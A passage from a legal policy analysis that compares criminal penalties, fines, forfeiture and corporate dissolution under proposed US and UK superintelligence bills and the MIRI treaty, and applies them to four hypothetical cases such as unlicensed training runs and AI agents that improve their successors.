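| MIRI treaty and MIRI agreement | Restricted research | "Proportionate" penalty, amount left blank | "Proportionate" penalty, amount left blank |
| Competition brief, 2023 | Developing general AI or ASI | Criminal penalty, left to each state | Left to each state |
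| Compute cap treaty; conditional AI safety treaty | Breaking the cap or a pause | None set | None set |

### Maximum sentences and mandatory minimums

A maximum sentence is the most a judge may impose, and most offenders get much less. Where there is a mandatory minimum, the judge cannot go below it, however sympathetic the offender. English law has few mandatory minimums. Murder carries an automatic life sentence, and an adult who illegally possesses a handgun normally gets at least five years.

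ControlAI's draft allows a prison sentence of "a term up to life", and the summary by Sanders and Casar allows "not more than 20 years". Both are maximums, so a judge could sentence a junior engineer to a few months. The American bill may also include other punishments, since Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) refers to "significant penalties", including the prison term.

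A British life sentence usually allows for release. The judge sets a minimum term, after which the Parole Board can free the prisoner if it considers the risk to the public acceptable. Released prisoners remain subject to recall to prison for the rest of their lives. In the US, Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed since November 1987, and good behaviour earns a prisoner at most 54 days off for each year of the sentence. Someone sentenced to 20 years under the US Ban Act would therefore serve about 17. A British engineer given a life sentence with a ten-year minimum might be free much sooner.

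The felony range that Mowshowitz gives for the 2024 CAIP bill, 10 to 25 years, could include a ten-year minimum sentence, or it could refer to a class of felony defined by its maximum sentence. Federal law defines a Class C felony as a crime with a maximum sentence of at least 10 but less than 25 years, and a Class A misdemeanour as one with a maximum of more than six months but no more than a year. Both of Mowshowitz's ranges match these classes almost exactly, so the bill may assign its offences to them without setting a minimum sentence.

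If so, the sentences could be much shorter than the range suggests. Where a statute assigns an offence to Class C without giving a term, the general maximum is 12 years. An engineer who broke a permit condition might then get two years instead of ten. Developers would still have an incentive to avoid applying for a permit. With maximums of 12 years for defying a refusal and one year for never applying, a determined developer would do worse by applying whenever the chance of refusal is above about 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the earlier calculation.

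### The sentencing factors in section 17

Section 17 of the UK Security Bill sets the same maximum for intentional development, reckless development and deployment. Under section 22, employees who merely contributed to the offence face that maximum too. Judges would therefore have to separate serious offenders from minor ones when sentencing, and section 17(4) tells them to consider:

- the offender's role in the activities and level of control over them;
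- whether the offender had executive or senior decision-making authority;
- any steps the offender took to prevent, limit or mitigate the risk;
- any cooperation with the authorities.

Senior authority covers all directors, including people who act as directors without a formal appointment, and anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the activities, whatever their job title. In the earlier example of a company that trains a model to attack networks, the research manager who designed the project would probably count as senior even without a seat on the board. The recruiter and the data engineer would not, and could expect much lighter sentences if they had no say in the project's aims.

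Under the third factor, a company's scientists could cite their voluntary safety measures to seek a shorter sentence, although those measures are no defence to a charge of intentional development. The factor is also broader than the recklessness rule, which ignores precautions designed only to manage a finished superintelligence. A secure containment building, for example, might count at sentencing because it limited the risk of operating the system.

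The list does not mention how close the work came to producing an ASI system, or whether the offender acted intentionally or recklessly. In England and Wales, the general law covers these factors by requiring courts to consider an offender's culpability and the harm the offence caused, was intended to cause or might foreseeably have caused. An offender who had slightly improved a mediocre hacking model would have a strong argument for leniency. Parliament could still make sentences more predictable by setting a lower maximum for recklessness.

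The factors apply only to offences under Part 2. Pursuing an accelerant is a Part 3 offence punishable by the "penalties" in section 17, so on a literal reading the court need not consider the factors. A judge would almost certainly consider them anyway, because the offender's role, precautions and cooperation affect sentences for most crimes.

### Defying an emergency order

The British and American drafts differ most in how they punish people who ignore a direct order to stop. Under the CAIP bill, defying an emergency order is a felony in the 10-to-25-year range. Under the British draft, disobeying an emergency direction carries at most two years in prison, although the Home Secretary can give one only when a system's abilities pose a material risk to national security.

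A British prosecutor could often add a more serious charge. An engineer who kept training a model after receiving the direction would have ignored a clear warning. That is evidence of recklessness under section 8, and reckless development carries up to life in prison. But the bill has no offence of reckless deployment, so prosecutors could not bring a similar charge against a company that bought a finished model and refused to switch it off. Its managers would face at most two years, unless the prosecution could prove that the model was an ASI system and that they intentionally operated it. A maximum of five or ten years would fit the offence better.

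For companies, by contrast, the draft sets no limit on the fine for disobeying a direction, and Crown Court fines are unlimited unless a statute caps them. In principle, a judge could therefore fine a company more for disobeying a direction from the Home Secretary than for building a superintelligence.

### Fines for companies

The maximum fine for an ASI offence is £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the business year before the offence, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore £18 million for any company with turnover below £180 million.

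If the offence continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of £20 billion,

maximum main fine = 10% × £20 billion = £2 billion

maximum daily fine = 5% × (£20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £2.7 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum main fine | Maximum daily fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | £18 million | None |
| £40 million | £18 million | About £5,500 |
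| £180 million | £18 million | About £25,000 |
| £20 billion | £2 billion | About £2.7 million |

A year of daily fines would cost the largest company £1 billion, half the main fine. However, section 10 treats a continuing offence as committed anew each day, so a prosecutor might charge a 30-day training run as 30 offences and ask for up to £2 billion for each. Section 17(3) suggests that the drafters intended one main fine plus a daily supplement, and English judges must in any case keep the total sentence proportionate to the offending as a whole. Parliament could remove the ambiguity by stating that the main fine applies once to each continuing offence.

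Turnover is a poor measure of an AI start-up's resources. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company would face a main fine of no more than £18 million, less than 1 per cent of the money it had raised, and no daily fine. Fast-growing companies also benefit because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's sales had tripled since then, the maximum would be about 3.3 per cent of its current turnover.

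A large company could try to limit its fine by training models in a separate subsidiary with no sales. The draft refers to "the person's" turnover, and a subsidiary is a separate legal person. A court could count the parent's turnover only if the prosecution convicted the parent too, perhaps by proving that its managers had directed the work. The Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media and search companies, has the same £18 million and 10 per cent figures, but lets the regulator base a penalty on the whole group's revenue when a parent and its subsidiary are jointly liable. ControlAI could add the same rule to its draft.

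The Home Secretary would set both the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover for neglected precautions, and could do so without a vote by MPs. The civil penalty for breaking the monitoring rules must be proportionate to the seriousness and length of the breach, but section 21 does not name the authority that would impose it or provide for an appeal.

In the United States, a company convicted of a felony can generally be fined up to $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. This limit would apply to the CAIP felonies unless the bill set higher amounts. A company that made $100 million from an unlicensed model could be fined up to $200 million, but one that had not yet sold anything or caused any loss might face a maximum of only $500,000.

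### Forfeiture and destruction

A court that convicts someone of an ASI offence under the UK Security Bill must order the forfeiture of relevant models, data, software, research records and hardware, and then their destruction unless investigators need them. A cluster of a thousand H100 chips is worth about $31 million by MIRI's price estimate, and the judge could not give it to a university instead of having it destroyed.

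The draft does not protect innocent owners. If the defendant had rented the chips from a cloud company, the company could lose them even if it knew nothing about the crime. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 protects owners better because it lets the court decide whether to order forfeiture and gives anyone with an interest in the property a chance to object.

Forfeiture might also fail in the cases prosecutors would find easiest to win. It covers items used in, or produced by, the development or operation "of an ASI system". The Leeds company in the earlier example had only improved a hacking model that was far from superintelligent, so its lawyers could argue that no ASI system had existed and there was nothing to forfeit. Extending the definition to systems with improved precursor skills would close this gap.

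### What the "corporate death penalty" would mean

"Corporate death penalty" is a political phrase that federal law does not define as a punishment. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*, by Stoll, explains that it generally means forcing a company to dissolve or revoking its authority to operate. According to Stoll, Sanders's office did not explain the procedure or what would happen to a company's property when it announced the US Ban Act. MeriTalk describes a legal action that would dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently stop it from doing business.

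Most American companies get their charters from a state, often Delaware, and that state's Attorney General can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. The federal government has no general power to do this, but Congress can let federal courts order dissolution, as it did in the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970, a law against organised crime. That statute requires the court to make "due provision for the rights of innocent persons", which for an AI company would include its customers, lenders and most of its staff.

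The word "charter" could also be confusing, because Stan uses it for the federal permission that AI companies would need after the pause. Cancelling that permission would be a much milder punishment than dissolution, since a company like Google would lose its advanced AI business but could keep selling advertisements.

Dissolving a company does not destroy its technology. Under Delaware law, a dissolved company normally has at least three years to sell its property, pay its debts and otherwise settle its affairs. A competitor might therefore buy the chips, the training data and any models that were legal to own. The department would supervise the destruction of an ASI system, but a company that had only broken the pause might have nothing that met that definition. Engineers who were not in prison could also start a new company immediately. British law partly addresses this problem by allowing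 a court to disqualify a convicted director from running companies for up to 15 years.

An American court cannot dissolve a company formed in another country. If Congress authorised these measures, a court could fine a Chinese developer, seize its American property or exclude it from the American market, but the company would continue to exist in China.

Dissolution is also hard to adjust to the seriousness of the offence because it is all or nothing, whereas a British judge can set a fine at any amount up to the maximum. The sponsors' summary gives no smaller penalty for a company that trained a coding assistant slightly above the pause's threshold. Because American companies are guilty of crimes that employees commit for the company's benefit, one engineer who disobeyed instructions and started a forbidden training run could expose the business to dissolution.

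A mistaken conviction would be almost impossible to undo. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm had about 28,000 employees in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then hardly any of the business was left.

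Congress should therefore reserve dissolution for companies whose senior managers ordered the crime or knowingly let it continue, and delay it until the company has exhausted its appeals. For other offences, the court could impose a fine, cancel the company's AI charter or appoint an outside monitor.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe their prison term as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The main American law on the subject is considerably harsher. Under 42 U.S.C. 2122, part of the Atomic Energy Act, it is a crime to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority. The penalties are in 42 U.S.C. 2272:

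- at least 25 years and up to life for the basic offence;
- at least 30 years and up to life if the offender uses the weapon, or possesses it and threatens to use it;
- life if anyone dies as a result.

The offender can also be fined up to $2 million. The minimum prison sentence for building an atomic bomb is five years longer than the maximum for building a superintelligence.

The sponsors may have been thinking of a different statute, 18 U.S.C. 832. It sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for willfully taking part in the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist group or of a state that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. That offence is "related to" developing nuclear weapons, so the claim is defensible if read narrowly, but it is wrong as a description of the usual penalty for making a nuclear weapon.

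Nuclear licensing is a closer comparison for the pause, because the pause stops work that the government may later allow. Someone who wilfully builds a nuclear reactor without a licence faces up to ten years in prison under the Atomic Energy Act, unless they mean to harm the United States or help a foreign country. An engineer who trained an ordinary model during the pause would face up to twenty years, according to the sponsors' summary. A ten-year maximum for breaking the pause would match the nuclear rule and reserve the twenty-year maximum for violations of the permanent ban.

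### The comparison with chemical weapons

The British life term matches British weapons law much more closely. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, anyone who uses, develops, produces or possesses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life. The maximum is the same for making biological or nuclear weapons.

Actual sentences have been much shorter. Ian Davison, a white supremacist from County Durham who had made the poison ricin, received ten years in 2010. Mohammed Ali, a Liverpool man who tried to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent, received eight years in 2015. Judges sentencing AI developers might use these cases as a rough guide, although neither involved a company or anything like the harm that ControlAI fears.

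The Chemical Weapons Act also gives defendants more protection than the UK Security Bill does. It allows people to work with toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes and for protection against chemical attack, so a chemist who makes a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks has not made an illegal weapon. The UK Security Bill has no such exception for the Leeds engineers, who taught a model to break into networks so that customers could defend themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Act, a court must also acquit defendants who prove that they neither knew nor suspected that an object was a chemical weapon, or that they reported it as soon as they reasonably could.

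The Chemical Weapons Act and the UK Security Bill both punish preparation as severely as the finished product. Under the Act, a person who builds a factory can face life imprisonment only if they intend it to produce chemical weapons. Under the Bill, deliberately improving a precursor skill is enough for a life sentence, even if the developer has no interest in superintelligence. A maximum of perhaps ten years for that conduct would still allow serious punishment, while reserving life imprisonment for people who set out to build or release an ASI system.

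## Four cases judged under each draft

A national bill usually covers only events in its own country, so each answer below assumes that the events happened there, even if the original case is set elsewhere. The MIRI treaty creates no crimes, so the answers for it describe what a member state would have to do.

The full text of the US Ban Act, now numbered S. 5493, settles two points that early accounts left open. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece that criticises the bill and quotes from it, reports that the bill forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy any system with even one of six listed precursor characteristics, including for internal use. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a prosecutor would not always have to prove knowledge.

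### A large model trained without permission

An American company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without asking permission. Renting the chips would cost about $70 million at the price used earlier. The run is 50 times the MIRI limit but half the 10^26 threshold in two enacted state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act.

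A run of this size is ordinary for a leading company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, states that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models took "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

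Under the US Ban Act, the company has committed a crime because its run is five times the pause's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run below that threshold would avoid the pause, but the model might still be illegal. The ban on precursor characteristics applies regardless of training compute, so it would cover a smaller model that could deceive people or help them design a biological weapon. After the pause, the company could train the larger model under a charter, but the model still could not have those characteristics.

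Under the 2024 CAIP bill, the company has probably committed a misdemeanour. The model would be high-concern if it were at or very near the frontier, and Kaplan's figures suggest that 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be enough for that. Using or improving it without a permit would then be an offence. If the model were well behind the frontier and had no dangerous abilities, it would be medium-concern and need no permit. But the company would still have had to register its training plan and test the model every month, and recklessly failing to do so could also be a misdemeanour. The offence would be a felony if the company had been refused a permit and trained the model anyway.

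Under the British draft, whether there was a crime would depend on whether the engineers had set out to improve a precursor skill such as hacking and, if they had not, on how they responded when it improved, as in the earlier Leeds example. Neither the size of the run nor the company's silence is a crime under this draft.

The MIRI treaty bans the run but requires the state to punish someone for it only if the company used it to develop a training method that the international agency had banned. Under Article IV, as published on the If Anyone Builds It site, the company could resume a halted run only with the agency's approval.

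### Post-training a model to give better medical answers

A university group downloads an openly available model and trains it further on medical textbooks, case reports and doctors' answers, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100 chips could do this in about six days for roughly $280,000. The researchers want the model to answer patients' questions more accurately.

The project would use twice the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so the state would have to forbid it. Splitting the work into two runs of exactly 10^23 FLOP would avoid the ban, which covers only runs "exceeding" the limit. Both runs would still have to be reported to the agency in advance, with all the training code. The agency's staff could also ask for supervised access to the data, which might be difficult if the researchers had promised patients confidentiality. The treaty requires safeguards against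 copying and unauthorised disclosure, but a hospital might still refuse to share its records.

Alternatively, the university could seek an exemption. The agency's executive council can create exceptions for activities such as medical technology and safety evaluations by a two-thirds vote (ten of its fifteen members). Under the treaty, these exceptions may allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The exception clause does not mention the separate limit on post-training. The council could probably still exempt the medical project, since the clause only gives examples of what an exception may do, but it would be better for the clause to mention post-training explicitly.

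Under the US Ban Act, the result depends mainly on the model the researchers downloaded. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the pause threshold, so improving the model would probably count as advanced AI development, even though the university used only a tiny fraction of that computation. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would remain far below the threshold after the medical training. The same project could therefore be a crime or fall outside the pause, depending on which free model the university chose.

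The ban on precursor characteristics could make even the smaller model illegal. If the model could help someone design a biological weapon, the university would violate the ban just by possessing it, before doing any medical training. The prosecution would have to show at least recklessness, so researchers who had read a published safety test showing that ability would be in a much weaker position than those who had found no sign of it.

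The CAIP bill would probably not make the project a crime. If the "final training run" means the university's own run, its 2 × 10^23 FLOP is below the medium-concern threshold. A court might hesitate to read the phrase that way, because a company could then finish a model trained on 10^26 FLOP with a short round of post-training and claim the lowest tier. The court would also have to consider the model's capabilities. If it was a high-concern model, the university could be guilty of improving it without a permit.

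A permit might be easy to get through the bill's short form, which Mowshowitz thought might be intended mostly for small post-training jobs. The bill would also exempt research and open-source applicants from fees. Mowshowitz argued that eligibility for the short form should depend on a system's abilities, since officials cannot be sure that people will use it only for its stated purpose. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, warned that a powerful model built for a narrow task might need broad knowledge to do it well. For example, a medical model that understands how viruses infect cells could also help someone make a more dangerous virus.

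The British draft deals with this risk by requiring precautions. Answering medical questions is not a precursor skill, so the researchers would commit no offence if they took those precautions, which might include removing from the training data any papers on making viruses more infectious.

The researchers could face a more serious charge if the model became materially better at independently designing biological weapons. They would then be in much the same position as the Leeds company, and a jury would probably acquit them if they had stopped as soon as tests showed the problem.

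### AI agents that improve their successors

A London laboratory gives AI agents access to a small cluster of chips and tells them to find better ways to train language models. The agents choose the experiments, run them overnight and use the results to plan the next ones. Their discoveries make the laboratory's next generation of agents more capable. Each experiment uses less than 10^22 FLOP, and no person approves the plans in advance.

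Leading laboratories already do some of this on a much larger scale. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two of them published separate disclosures in September 2026 showing that AI was increasingly building its own next version. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. The company now measures how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people can oversee and intervene in the agents' actions.

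There is also evidence that this work speeds up progress. Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate does not show that the agents worked without human direction, which is the important question under the British draft.

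The London laboratory would be guilty under section 14 of that draft, assuming the Home Secretary had made the necessary regulations. The result would change if a researcher approved every plan before the agents carried it out. Watching the agents and being able to stop them would not be enough. Anthropic's measurements of oversight might help a defendant show that people could intervene, but a court would also need records of who approved what and when.

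Under the US Ban Act, human approval would make no difference. The bill's first precursor characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the laboratory's agents have that capacity even under close supervision. A company could violate the ban by owning such an agent, even if the company used it only to write customer emails. Investors who knew what the agent could do might also be guilty of funding it.

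This interpretation would probably cover products already in use. When the bill's sponsors announced it, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason argues that, by this description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories already have. A defence lawyer could answer that a model that helps with coding and experiments does not automate the whole research process. But the words "greatly accelerate" would still be a problem for a company whose progress had doubled largely because of AI. Congress could reduce the dispute by specifying which stages of research a system must be able to complete without help, and how well.

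In an interview released on 11 November, Casar also suggested a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He said it should be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A narrower bill would need a definition that distinguished the London laboratory from a company whose engineers use AI to find mistakes in their code. The British test of human approval would be a useful starting point, since it depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do. Kaplan similarly argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight".

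Under the CAIP bill, the laboratory's criminal liability depends on which models it uses. Each experiment is too small to reach the medium-concern threshold, but the agents themselves may be frontier models, and using or improving those without a permit would be a misdemeanour. If the laboratory had a permit on condition that it did not automate its research, knowingly breaking that condition would be a felony. The agency would have reason to set such a condition, because it must consider whether a model could advance AI capabilities when deciding on a deployment permit. If the laboratory used small, specialised agents with no dangerous abilities, it would probably commit no crime.

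The MIRI treaty places no limit on training runs this small, but its rules on restricted research cover the agents' work because the agents are looking for ways to make AI more capable. If the agency has banned that line of research, the state must penalise the laboratory. The laboratory could not avoid the penalty by claiming that its agents did the research, because Article IX applies to organisations as well as researchers. It could lawfully continue if the agency allowed the work under monitoring and it followed the conditions.

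### A cloud provider with a suspicious customer

A London cloud provider rents 2,000 chips to a customer who claims to be developing software for banks. A support engineer sees files suggesting that the customer is training a model to break into networks. The provider suspects an offence, decides not to ask questions and keeps renting out the chips.

Under the British draft, the provider would owe a civil penalty for keeping quiet unless it had a reasonable excuse. The penalty must take account of how far the failure could foreseeably contribute to the development of ASI. The Home Secretary would also have to publish guidance on the signs that should make a provider suspicious. If the files matched a sign in that guidance, the provider could not easily argue that the engineer had been guessing.

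Continuing to supply the chips could also be a crime. The prosecution would argue under section 7 that the provider had recklessly facilitated ASI development. If the customer's model had become materially better at hacking, the provider's service would be materially connected to that improvement, so the presumption of substantial risk could apply to the provider as well as the customer. The engineer's report would count as a warning. The provider's best defence would be that the evidence was weak and that a reasonable company would have investigated before cutting off a customer, but doing nothing would be much harder to defend.

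The draft does not specify whether a provider that reports its suspicion may continue the service. Stopping immediately might alert the customer, who could delete the evidence, but continuing might help the customer finish the model. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a transaction involves money laundering can report it and ask for consent to proceed. It may go ahead if the authorities do not refuse within seven working days. ControlAI could add a similar procedure for cloud providers, perhaps with a shorter deadline.

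The US Ban Act is less clear about suppliers. Under general American law, someone who helps with a crime usually has to know about it to be guilty. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice to an armed drug deal must have known in advance that someone would have a gun. By that reasoning, the cloud provider's suspicion would not normally be enough to convict it. A provider that believed its customer was probably breaking the law and deliberately avoided confirming it could be at greater risk of conviction.

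The ban on possessing a system with a precursor characteristic could support a more direct charge. The listed characteristics include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the customer's model is stored on the provider's machines. A prosecutor could argue that the provider possesses the model and has been reckless about what it can do. The provider would answer that it only rents out storage, especially if the customer encrypted the files and held the only key. Congress should settle this by defining possession as control over a model and creating a separate offence for suppliers who know what a customer is doing.

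The provider's liability could also depend on how the customer paid. Renting chips at the normal price is not funding the customer, since the money goes to the provider. But cloud companies sometimes invest in AI start-ups by giving them computing credits. If the provider had given this customer $5 million in credits in exchange for a share of the business, a prosecutor could argue that the provider had funded a banned system.

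Under the CAIP bill, the provider's liability would depend on its hardware permit. If the permit required it to investigate suspicious customers, knowingly failing to do so would be a felony, and recklessly failing could be a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz does not describe a general duty to report suspicions, so a provider whose permit did not require reporting might commit no offence by keeping quiet.

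The MIRI treaty does not require the state to penalise the provider. Article IX covers those who conduct restricted research, and hosting a customer's computers only assists that research. A member state could create an offence for suppliers, and has good reason to, because a provider may notice a hidden project before inspectors do.

### Results

| Case | 2024 CAIP bill | UK Security Bill | US Ban Act | MIRI treaty |
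|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without permission | Probably a misdemeanour; a felony after a refusal | No crime from the computation alone; possible crime if hacking or another precursor skill improves | Crime during the pause | Banned; state must stop the run but need not penalise it |
| Medical post-training with 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Probably no crime; misdemeanour if the model needs a permit | No crime if the researchers take precautions and no precursor skill improves | Crime if the original model exceeded 10^25 FLOP; possible crime if it has a precursor characteristic | Banned without an exception; legal if split into two reported runs |
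| Agents choosing experiments to improve their successors | Misdemeanour if they are unlicensed frontier models | Crime unless a person approves each important stage | Crime if they can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | State must penalise the work if the agency has banned it |
| Renting chips to a suspicious customer | Depends on the provider's permit | Civil penalty for not reporting; possible crime of reckless facilitation | Possible crime if the provider possesses or funds the customer's model | State need not penalise the provider |

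No case leads to a penalty under every draft regardless of the details, but automated research comes closest. All four drafts would penalise the London laboratory if its agents were unlicensed frontier models, nobody had approved their experiments, and the international agency had banned that line of work. The laboratory uses the least computation of the four cases, but its work could speed up the development of every later model, so the drafts do not rely on compute limits alone to control it.

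Only the MIRI treaty would forbid the medical project if the university used a model such as DeepSeek-V3, took the British precautions and found no dangerous abilities. It is the only one of the four with a separate limit on post-training. The drawback is that harmless improvements also need an exception.

Only the British draft penalises any supplier that fails to report a suspicion. It does not license computing equipment, so the government would depend on suppliers to tell it what their customers were doing. The CAIP bill can impose similar duties through hardware permits, while the MIRI treaty relies on international monitoring of the sites that house the chips.

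Only the US Ban Act would punish a company that keeps a model capable of automating AI research but never uses it. Its ban depends on what a system can do, and a company could start using a stored model at any time.

Every case that is a crime under the CAIP bill is also a crime under at least one other draft. Many of the bill's distinctive offences, such as lying in a permit application or going ahead after a refusal, apply to people who have already dealt with the agency. The company, the university and the laboratory never applied for a permit.

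## Drafts without prison terms and the dispute over criminal law

Most proposed frontier AI laws would not create new crimes. They would make developers pay for harm, publish their safety plans or obey a regulator's orders, and would leave enforcement mainly to the civil courts.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released two model bills for US states in July 2026. One, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, as American courts do with companies that blast with explosives. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and control a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

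A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI agent running factory equipment wrecked $1.2 billion of machinery over eight months, the owners could sue the developer without proving carelessness. If the damage were $900 million and nobody was hurt, they would have to rely on ordinary law.

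The bill exempts universities, cloud providers and businesses that merely use a model. But it could make some executives personally liable, because a "developer" includes anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training or release. A chief executive who directed the work might owe the full damages, while a board member who only attended meetings would not.

The state's Attorney General could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm affected critical infrastructure. But the bill does not define a violation, and its liability section does not forbid anything. If one fault killed 300 people, the maximum penalty might be $5 million or $1.5 billion, depending on whether the deaths counted as one violation or 300.

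### Liability for defective models

For smaller harms, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* relies on product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a faulty car. The bill sets no minimum amount of damage, but the victim must show that the model was defective. The court would consider how well the developer had tested and secured the model, and whether a person had a realistic chance of stopping it. A stop button would count for little if the model acted too fast for anyone to press it. Businesses that distribute or deploy a defective model could share the liability.

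The FLI bill would require developers to keep their test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records in a lawsuit, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case. The UK Security Bill instead makes it a crime to destroy required records.

### Published safety plans

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, suits a fast-changing technology better than "static regulations or licensure" (Ball, 2025). The draft would also require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would cover the dangerous abilities they test for, the conditions for stopping training and the executives responsible. The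 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could seek injunctions and civil penalties.

Ball's draft requires the developer to have a plan with stopping rules but does not expressly require the developer to follow it. The FTC could probably still act against a company that trained past its own stopping point, because the agency has long treated broken public promises as deceptive, but an explicit duty to comply would be safer.

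New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million and models above 10^26 FLOP must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the Act does not let victims sue.

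Since each company writes its own framework, it can avoid penalties by promising less. For example, instead of pledging to stop training if a model can design a nerve agent, it could pledge to "consider appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to violate. The Act allows the state to make rules, but a firmer solution is for the government to set minimum contents for every framework, as the FRONTIER Act would.

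### Criminal clauses in the bills before Congress

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte wrote the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Breaking the order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and "willful violations are criminal", though the summary gives no prison term.

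A developer would have more protection under the FRONTIER Act than under the British draft, which allows emergency directions of up to six months and gives companies no right of appeal. A provisional order under the Act would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

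The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an "entity", so an order would normally name a company. Prosecutors could still use the general law on accomplices to charge an executive who made the company defy the order.

The criminal clause seems to have been added late. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have enforced its rules with civil penalties and injunctions, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

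Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who wrote the SAFE AI Act, released an outline of their plans on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

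| Bill | How the government could stop a model | Criminal clause |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, for wilfully breaking an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Power to block dangerous models | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Refusing approval for release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Blocking release, emergency halts, limits on how fast capabilities grow | None reported |

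A bill marked "None reported" may still contain offences. Hashim and colleagues mention no criminal clause in their comparison of the three current bills, but the comparison is short and also omits fines. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Even if the bill creates no offences, a developer who knowingly lied to those evaluators could face prosecution under the existing federal law on false statements.

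### How a civil order can still lead to prison

Ball's draft has no criminal clause, but an executive who defied an injunction under it could still go to prison for contempt of court, as can anyone who defies a court order, even in a civil case. Kevin Trudeau, who sold books through television advertisements, settled a case with the FTC in 2004 by agreeing not to misrepresent what his books said. He then misrepresented a weight-loss book in advertisements, and in 2014 a federal judge sentenced him to ten years for criminal contempt.

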